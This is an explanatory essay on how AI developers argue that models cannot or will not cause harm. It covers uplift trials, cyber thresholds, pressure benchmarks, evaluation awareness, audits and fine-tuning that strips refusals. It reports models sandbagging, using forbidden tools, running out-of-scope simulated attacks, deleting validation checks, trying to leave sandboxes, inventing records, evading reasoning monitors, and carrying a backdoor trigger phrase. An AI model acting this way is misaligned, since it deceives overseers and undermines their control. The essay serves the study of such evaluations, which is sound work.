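A model may do well on written tests and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests such as ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which are sets of questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest attempt to measure the work itself, a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025.

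The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants had to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

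The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to reliably detect a difference, so this result does not prove that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

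The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They did this after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. It estimates that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models might therefore have made beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. Other results lean towards a modest benefit. More people in the group with AI models got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others.

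The trial supports the fairly narrow inability claim that the models available in mid-2025 could not enable most beginners to complete this sequence of tasks in eight weeks. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the final weeks. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain the result. The trial was probably easier than the work a real beginner would face, who would have to obtain the materials and carry out the whole project from start to finish.

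But the trial measured what beginners got out of the models, which may be far less than the models could give. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, which a beginner has little chance of noticing. A trained biologist might have noticed the errors and asked again. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, or what happens when people build better tools around a model. The result also isn't direct evidence about newer models. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with existing biological and chemical weapons, so the 2025 trial isn't good evidence that today's models can't provide such help.

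### Failing on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the model was trying. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. The testers may not have worked hard enough to bring it out, or the model may have sandbagged, deliberately underperforming for some strategic purpose such as avoiding a shutdown. An inability claim therefore always includes a small propensity claim, that the model does its best when tested.

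The main check is to fine-tune the model on good examples of the task. Prompting relies on the model's cooperation, but fine-tuning changes its parameters directly, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability it already has. If its score jumps after a little fine-tuning, the earlier failures probably understated its ability, whatever caused them.

Goemans and colleagues think that a scheming model could get round this only if its abilities had made a sudden, large jump. They suggest watching for such jumps by tracking how performance changes with size across a family of models. Anthropic is less sure that change will be gradual. Its August risk report lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

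Fine-tuning can also miss an ability without any jump. The model may be able to do the task in a different way from the one in the examples, or it may learn the examples without generalizing to new cases. So a high score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence about the model's abilities than a low one.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive testers in this way, and they considered the problem less relevant to cases about misuse alone. Developers now take it more seriously. Anthropic's risk report treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat and argues that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated, which is a weaker claim than that the models couldn't do it. To sandbag on a test, a model must also recognise the test, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking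 behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than its other recent models did. This isn't evidence that they held anything back, but it makes it harder than it was two years earlier to assume good faith without testing for it.

### "Cannot rule out"

One clear success disproves a claim that a model is unable to do something, but failures can only limit what it might be able to do. As models approach a capability threshold, developers therefore tend to switch from saying that a model lacks the ability to saying that they can't be sure.

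OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development.

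With this wording, OpenAI withdrew the claim that Astra lacks the abilities, without claiming that it has them. That was reason enough for OpenAI to tighten security around the model and pause internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company now believed it did.

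The evidence for that last step was a record of successes rather than failures. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it assembled a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. These results are for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. The standard service is more restrictive.

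Interpreting a working attack on a hardened browser doesn't require a confidence interval. Contamination would have been a serious objection to a high score, but it can't explain the discovery of previously unknown flaws.

Since then OpenAI has given the same rating to other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers a model that costs half as much to use as its predecessor. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* covers another, which OpenAI says helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI no longer claims that its models are unable to hack at this level, so it must rely on their behaviour and on safeguards. In biology it still makes a limited inability claim, since it rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High, one level below Critical.

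Anthropic also still makes an inability claim about CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It carefully says that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as lacking CB-2 capabilities, which describes a decision as much as a finding. It reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.2 in November. That verdict also covers Fable 5.2, which is again the same underlying model as Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

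The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model's help. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said that they could not have finished in that time without it. These are the participants' own impressions, but they suggest that the model is useful to experts. Anthropic bases its case on the teams' low feasibility scores and the model's failures of judgement.

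The six steps help locate the weak points in this argument. Teams reported significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. If those problems lowered the scores, the exercise understated what the model could do, and a well-organised group might be able to fix them. The weaknesses in judgement may not last either, even for this model. Thezvi expects somebody to find a way round them eventually, and he isn't convinced that this kind of exercise would give any warning. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August risk report records an update to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a valid comparison of its verdicts on different models requires checking that it used the same threshold for each.

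## Evidence that a model would not do harm

To call Astra itself safe, and not just the service around it, OpenAI has to argue that the model would not use its hacking ability for harm. This argument needs measurements of how the model behaves in many situations, including some that give it a reason to misbehave. It also needs a reason to expect the same behaviour once people use the model, which is usually the weaker part of the argument.

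A single bad result weakens a propensity claim less than it weakens an inability claim. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand tests, the developer can still truthfully report a low propensity. Whether that rate is low enough depends on the harm and on how often people will put the model in that situation. So a propensity claim is a claim about how often a model misbehaves in particular situations, even if the company only writes "well aligned".

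### Distribution shift and rare failures

Clymer and colleagues' two main worries about arguments from behaviour are distribution shift and rare failures. *Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between testing and use. For example, a developer might test an agent on ten-minute coding tasks, while customers leave it running for two days with access to their email. The developer would learn very little about the two-day job by repeating the ten-minute tests.

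*Rare failures* happen too seldom for tests to catch but often enough to matter when millions of people use the model. If a model behaves well in every trial, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3 divided by the number of trials, as with a run of failed attempts at a dangerous task. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million times, a developer therefore needs about three million trials without a lapse, or about 4.7 million if there is one lapse. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still produce about 100 failures in that time.

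Testing a model on three million short questions is feasible, because software can send them and grade the answers. Three million agent tasks at ten minutes each would take 57 years of running time, or about three weeks if a thousand copies of the model work at once. Finding three million different situations is harder still, and running a thousand scenarios three thousand times each doesn't solve this, because the repeats aren't independent. The bound also assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of the situations the model meets in use, which is false under distribution shift, however many tests are run.

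Testers can learn more from fewer trials by concentrating on situations where misbehaviour is more likely. If a model behaves well under much stronger temptation than it will face in use, that is some reason to expect it to behave well in use.

### Twelve models under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) applies this kind of temptation systematically. Each task gives the model a job and two software tools that could both complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other by name and describe the damage it would do. The tasks involve hacking, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission. The tools are simulated, so the researchers can observe what a model would do with a dangerous ability it doesn't yet have.

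Every call to the safe tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The model can try again, give up, or use the forbidden tool. It receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages urging it to finish, with senders ranging from automated notification systems to board members. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to restrict or replace the model, offers of more power, and hints that hardly anyone is checking its actions. Combining these with 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

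Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, and these rows show some of them with the average for all twelve.

| Model | No pressure messages | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
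| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe when tested without pressure, but under pressure one used the forbidden tool in about an eighth of the tasks and the other in more than three quarters. A developer who tested them only without pressure would have missed this difference.

For the last column, the researchers gave the harmful tool a bland name. A tool whose name showed that it would force its way to higher privileges to read some logs became one that "enables direct log access". The tool did the same thing and the instructions contained the same warning, but o4-mini used it almost four times as often, so some of the apparent caution was a reaction to alarming words. The models' own statements were also a poor guide to their behavior. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models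 said they were not in more than 99 percent of cases.

These scores do not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Because the safe tool always fails, a model can finish the job only by breaking a rule, and a single violation counts against it even if it comes after more than a hundred turns. The forbidden tool is also easier to use, since the model has to gather information before it can call the safe one. This makes the temptation realistic, but it means the scores partly reflect how models respond to convenience. The models were current in 2025, and developers have replaced most of them. Even a perfect score on all 5,874 tasks would show only that a model's failure rate was below about one in 2,000, and only if the tasks were independent.

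### How a propensity differs from an ability

More ability never makes a test-taker worse at a task, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this difference into mathematics. They start from a formula that exam designers use for ability:

*P*(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The chance of success is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and higher when ability exceeds difficulty.

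Now suppose that θ is a model's aversion to risk, and that the question offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, so only a model between them chooses best. The formula therefore needs a lower edge *l* and an upper edge *u*:

*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

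The first σ shrinks when the model has too little of the trait, and the second shrinks when it has too much. The factor *A* rescales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near 50 percent at both edges. If *u* goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability, the special case in which having too much does no harm.

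They set the band for the money question from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, a model at 1 has about a 54 percent chance, and a model at 3 has about a 4 percent chance.

One study gave language models system prompts that pushed them in either direction on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. For most models and traits, the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. A measured propensity therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a customer who writes different instructions may get different behaviour.

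The researchers then trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. One version used only the abilities each question demanded, and others also used the traits. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On questions that tempt a model to answer when it lacks the information to do so, adding the habit of overreaching raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks not designed around these traits, the gain was 0.019 when the program had not been trained on the benchmark, and close to zero when it had.

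The gain is small, though it appears where distribution shift would make other predictions worse. The traits are also mild, and a model's preference for red doesn't help predict whether it would sabotage its developer. For the worst harms, only one edge of the band may matter, since a model can't be too unwilling to help with a nerve agent. The band is more useful for thinking about refusals in general. Training that makes a model refuse dangerous chemistry questions more often can also make it refuse a student's homework, and a developer who measures only one edge won't notice this.

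### Astra outside its scope

Tests of two OpenAI models have produced unfavourable evidence about propensity. The British institute AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assigned scope, in 29.2 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or suppliers that the eventual victim relies on. All the attacks were simulated.

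These figures describe the model rather than the service, but they count completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so some of the difference may come from attacks that Sol started and couldn't finish. Counting attempts would separate willingness from skill. The distinction may not matter to people whose systems are at risk, but it matters to developers, because training against misbehaviour would not make the model a worse hacker.

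The other model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier despite its Critical rating, so bad behaviour stopped a release when dangerous ability had not.

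### When a model recognises the test

All of these measurements rest on the assumption that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. It also weakens companies' safety policies because the thresholds in those policies rely on tests, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

In 2025, researchers at the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, made an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from each, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests.

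That September, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study in which they trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding something from the user. But The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

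In o3, this awareness grew during a stretch of training that was meant to improve capability, came before any safety training, and contained no alignment tests. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests that o3's reasoning identified as alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share of capability tests it identified as alignment tests stayed at zero, so o3 had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test. But in many of the alignment tests, its misaligned actions stayed about as common as before or became more common.

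In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming is reasoning about graders or monitors that lie outside the scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the end of that capability training and o3's release. The model may have come to behave well for the right reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

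Nearly all measurements of evaluation awareness share this weakness, because they count what the model writes. They probably miss some cases where a model recognises a test, and the cases they do detect keep increasing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses the problem, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises its account. Each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even simulations that start from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

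Other developers' models show the same trend. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

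Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they often notice the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

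The model's results depended on what it thought the test was for. According to Infobae, it succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which it correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of runs in which it thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads. A model that suspects an attack may treat the warning itself as part of the attack, which would explain the difference. Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment to check the cause. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

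The matching between tests and real cases was approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result weakens the view that tests can only make a model look safer than it is. It is also a reason for some caution about bad results such as AISI's, since a model that misreads a simulation may do things in it that it wouldn't do for a customer.

A week later, a blogger found a large effect in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat on a task, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line describing the setting as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one setting, and peralice calls it very tentative.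 The result still fits with Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, because the line reveals both that the setting is a test and what it tests.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performs similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores may hide a decline in alignment, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

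### Audits, monitoring and model internals

Developers can reply that they don't rely on tests alone. OpenAI combines fixed test sets with monitoring and adversarial audits, and Anthropic makes parallel arguments in its risk reports.

Monitoring data come from real work, so they suffer much less from distribution shift, and they can supply the millions of trials needed to detect rare failures. But someone has to notice each failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, a clean record of three million cases supports a failure rate of one in 500,000, not one in a million. Monitoring also records behaviour only up to the present, and most of the data arrive after release, when a failure can hurt someone.

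In an audit, investigators search for bad behaviour instead of running a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget for this. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user. An ordinary test might have missed these, because its author has to think of the misbehaviour in advance. Persistent probing can also expose a tendency that training has only suppressed. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Alignment training suppressed the goal, but The Decoder reports that adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back.

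Research on model internals tries to avoid relying on what a model writes. One method uses a *probe*, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the numbers a model computes while it works. A probe might detect that the model recognizes a test even when its written reasoning never mentions this. Researchers need to check a probe's readings against cases where the answer is already known, so OpenAI wants to validate such methods now, while models still write down much of this reasoning. Training a model to satisfy a probe could teach it to avoid detection.

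Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy, doubts that audits currently add much. Auditors should not expect to catch a model that often knows when it is being audited and can strategically hide its aims. In one recent exercise, auditors failed to identify a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Redwood therefore proposes measuring how well models can evade detection, including how well they notice tests and keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. Good behaviour in tests and audits is stronger evidence if the model is bad at hiding.

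A propensity claim would then depend partly on an inability claim, that the model can't hide its misbehaviour from the people checking it. The inability claim is getting harder to defend. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

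## Why refusal claims weaken once others can retrain the model

A behavioural test measures one version of a model, and its results may no longer hold if somebody trains that version further. Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to lose this way. Refusal training can leave the model's knowledge in place, so someone can undo it by training the model to stop declining, without teaching it any chemistry or hacking.

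*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) offers some evidence that retraining removes a model's habit of refusing and leaves most of the rest alone. After training on harmful examples, three small open-weight models complied with most harmful requests. Probes of their internal computations could still separate harmful hacking requests from harmless ones, scoring above 0.97 out of 1 in the later stages of all three models, about as well as before the retraining. The difference was still present in the models' computations, but it no longer led them to refuse. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so this doesn't prove how refusal works.

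### Ten examples and twenty cents

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, both widely used at the time. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after retraining, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

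| What the extra training contained | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| A hundred harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Ten examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary, harmless instruction data | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting figures differ because each test used different standing instructions. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents.

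The last row matters most to people with no bad intentions. Qi and colleagues retrained a model on a popular set of harmless examples, of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful, and it became several times more likely to give a very harmful answer. They suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that learning to be more helpful may work against learning to refuse. They give the example of a company that adapts a model as a tutor for high school students and trusts the original developer's safety training to carry over. The developer's refusal figures no longer apply to the tutor, even though nobody attacked it.

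Mixing a hundred examples of refusals into the training data with the hundred harmful examples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a rate of very harmful answers of 23.0 percent instead of 91.8 percent, which was still more than ten times the original rate.

### Attempts to make refusals permanent

Newer open-weight models are also easy to retrain. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models against nine kinds of tampering, or changes to a model's weights or internal computations. For each model, they searched for the most effective version of each attack, as a determined attacker would. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

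An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition the results can mislead, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but be useless. One attack made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its general score from 59 to 18 percent.

Even with this condition, the worst attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

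If refusal training left some lasting protection, the finished assistants should have been harder to corrupt than their base models. Qwen's were slightly harder to corrupt, but Llama's were slightly easier, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone didn't protect them. The scores show that the refusals are gone, but they don't measure whether an answer would help anyone carry out a harmful act. Someone would still have to test what the model can do without the refusals.

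Several research groups have tried to train refusals that survive tampering. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 with such a defence. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. It lost some of those points by ignoring the required answer format and the rest by getting questions wrong.

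Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. Two left the Llama models with general scores below 0.1, but the attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Four others made almost no difference.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. With careful tuning, one of them cut a Qwen model's score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore stop a casual attacker, or limit the damage when a customer innocently retrains a model. But it doesn't support a claim that an open-weight model will keep refusing, because the attacker chooses how strong an attack to use. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while the best result in outsiders' tests is several hundred. Anyone judging a claim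 of "tamper-resistant" refusals should therefore ask who carried out the attacks.

### When the developer rents out the retraining

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own computers and can check what its customers do, but it may still rely too much on the original refusals. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), providers don't repeat the expensive part of safety training after a customer's fine-tuning, so they implicitly assume that the refusals will survive it.

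A customer who counts refusals may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less safe, because the refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the remaining answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning on ordinary data. The model answered fewer harmful requests than the open-weight models did, but some of its answers were more toxic than before fine-tuning, including a threat to kill the user for voting.

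*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) lists providers' three main defences: screening the customer's training data, testing the finished model, and moderating its use. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in the first two. Their ten training examples without openly harmful content got past every screening tool they tried. They also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave very harmful answers to 4.2 percent of test requests without the phrase and 63.3 percent of those with it, so a provider who tested only without the phrase would have passed the model.

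*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* proposes using an AI agent to check for harmful fine-tuning. The agent can read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, so it could catch what a fixed test misses. Because the agent is outside the model, a provider that relies on it is making a safeguard claim. The original refusal figures can't support that claim, so the provider needs evidence about how many bad versions its checks catch.

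These experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are much older than OpenAI's current models, and the company may have improved its checks since. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer screen the data others use to retrain it. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of other open-weight models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

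OpenAI researchers considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b extensively but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its ability on general benchmarks. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

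One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20 percent.

The retrained model did less well on other tests. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill. On the four main biology tests, it was about level with OpenAI's o3 on one and behind it on the others, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Retraining barely changed the hacking results. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and no version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

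The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It compared gpt-oss-120b with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. The comparison concerns *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already get.

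OpenAI could therefore rely on two claims that don't depend on the model continuing to refuse. The first is an inability claim, that the model stays below High even when a skilled attacker retrains it. The second is a marginal-risk claim, that an attacker would gain little by using this model instead of another. The marginal-risk claim could be true of a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available, so it needs evidence about the other models as well.

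### Objections to the comparison

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published the scores at which a model counts as High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share or explain them. Outsiders can therefore see the retrained model's scores but not how close they came to the limit. The margin may not have been wide, since o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that METR discusses.

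METR's review was also limited. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the result for others to build on.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the Chinese models for harm, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. Correcting this would probably strengthen their marginal-risk claim, because gpt-oss would look like less of an advance over stronger rivals. But it would not show that the absolute level of danger is low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the same biology results as more alarming, and stresses that the best models,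 including open ones, scored within five points of experts on a test of hands-on knowledge.

The result of the comparison also depends on when the developer makes it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the retrained version generally stronger than DeepSeek's model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. They supported its conclusion that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Including them was reasonable, but their arrival made the release look safer even though gpt-oss had not changed.

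In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi calls combining an absolute limit with a relative one reasonable. He worries that the relative limit lets a careful developer release riskier models as less careful developers do, and that much depends on what "substantially" means. If each new open-weight model scores three points above the previous best, no single release looks like a large step, but after ten releases the best score is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same danger and say that developers must weigh absolute risk too.

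According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since the release. OpenAI had allowed for this in its argument, so these versions don't refute it. But Transformer also notes that developers make release decisions on their own judgement, with no shared standard. A developer that had published the same weights based on a refusal rate would not have broken any shared rule.

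### What survives each form of release

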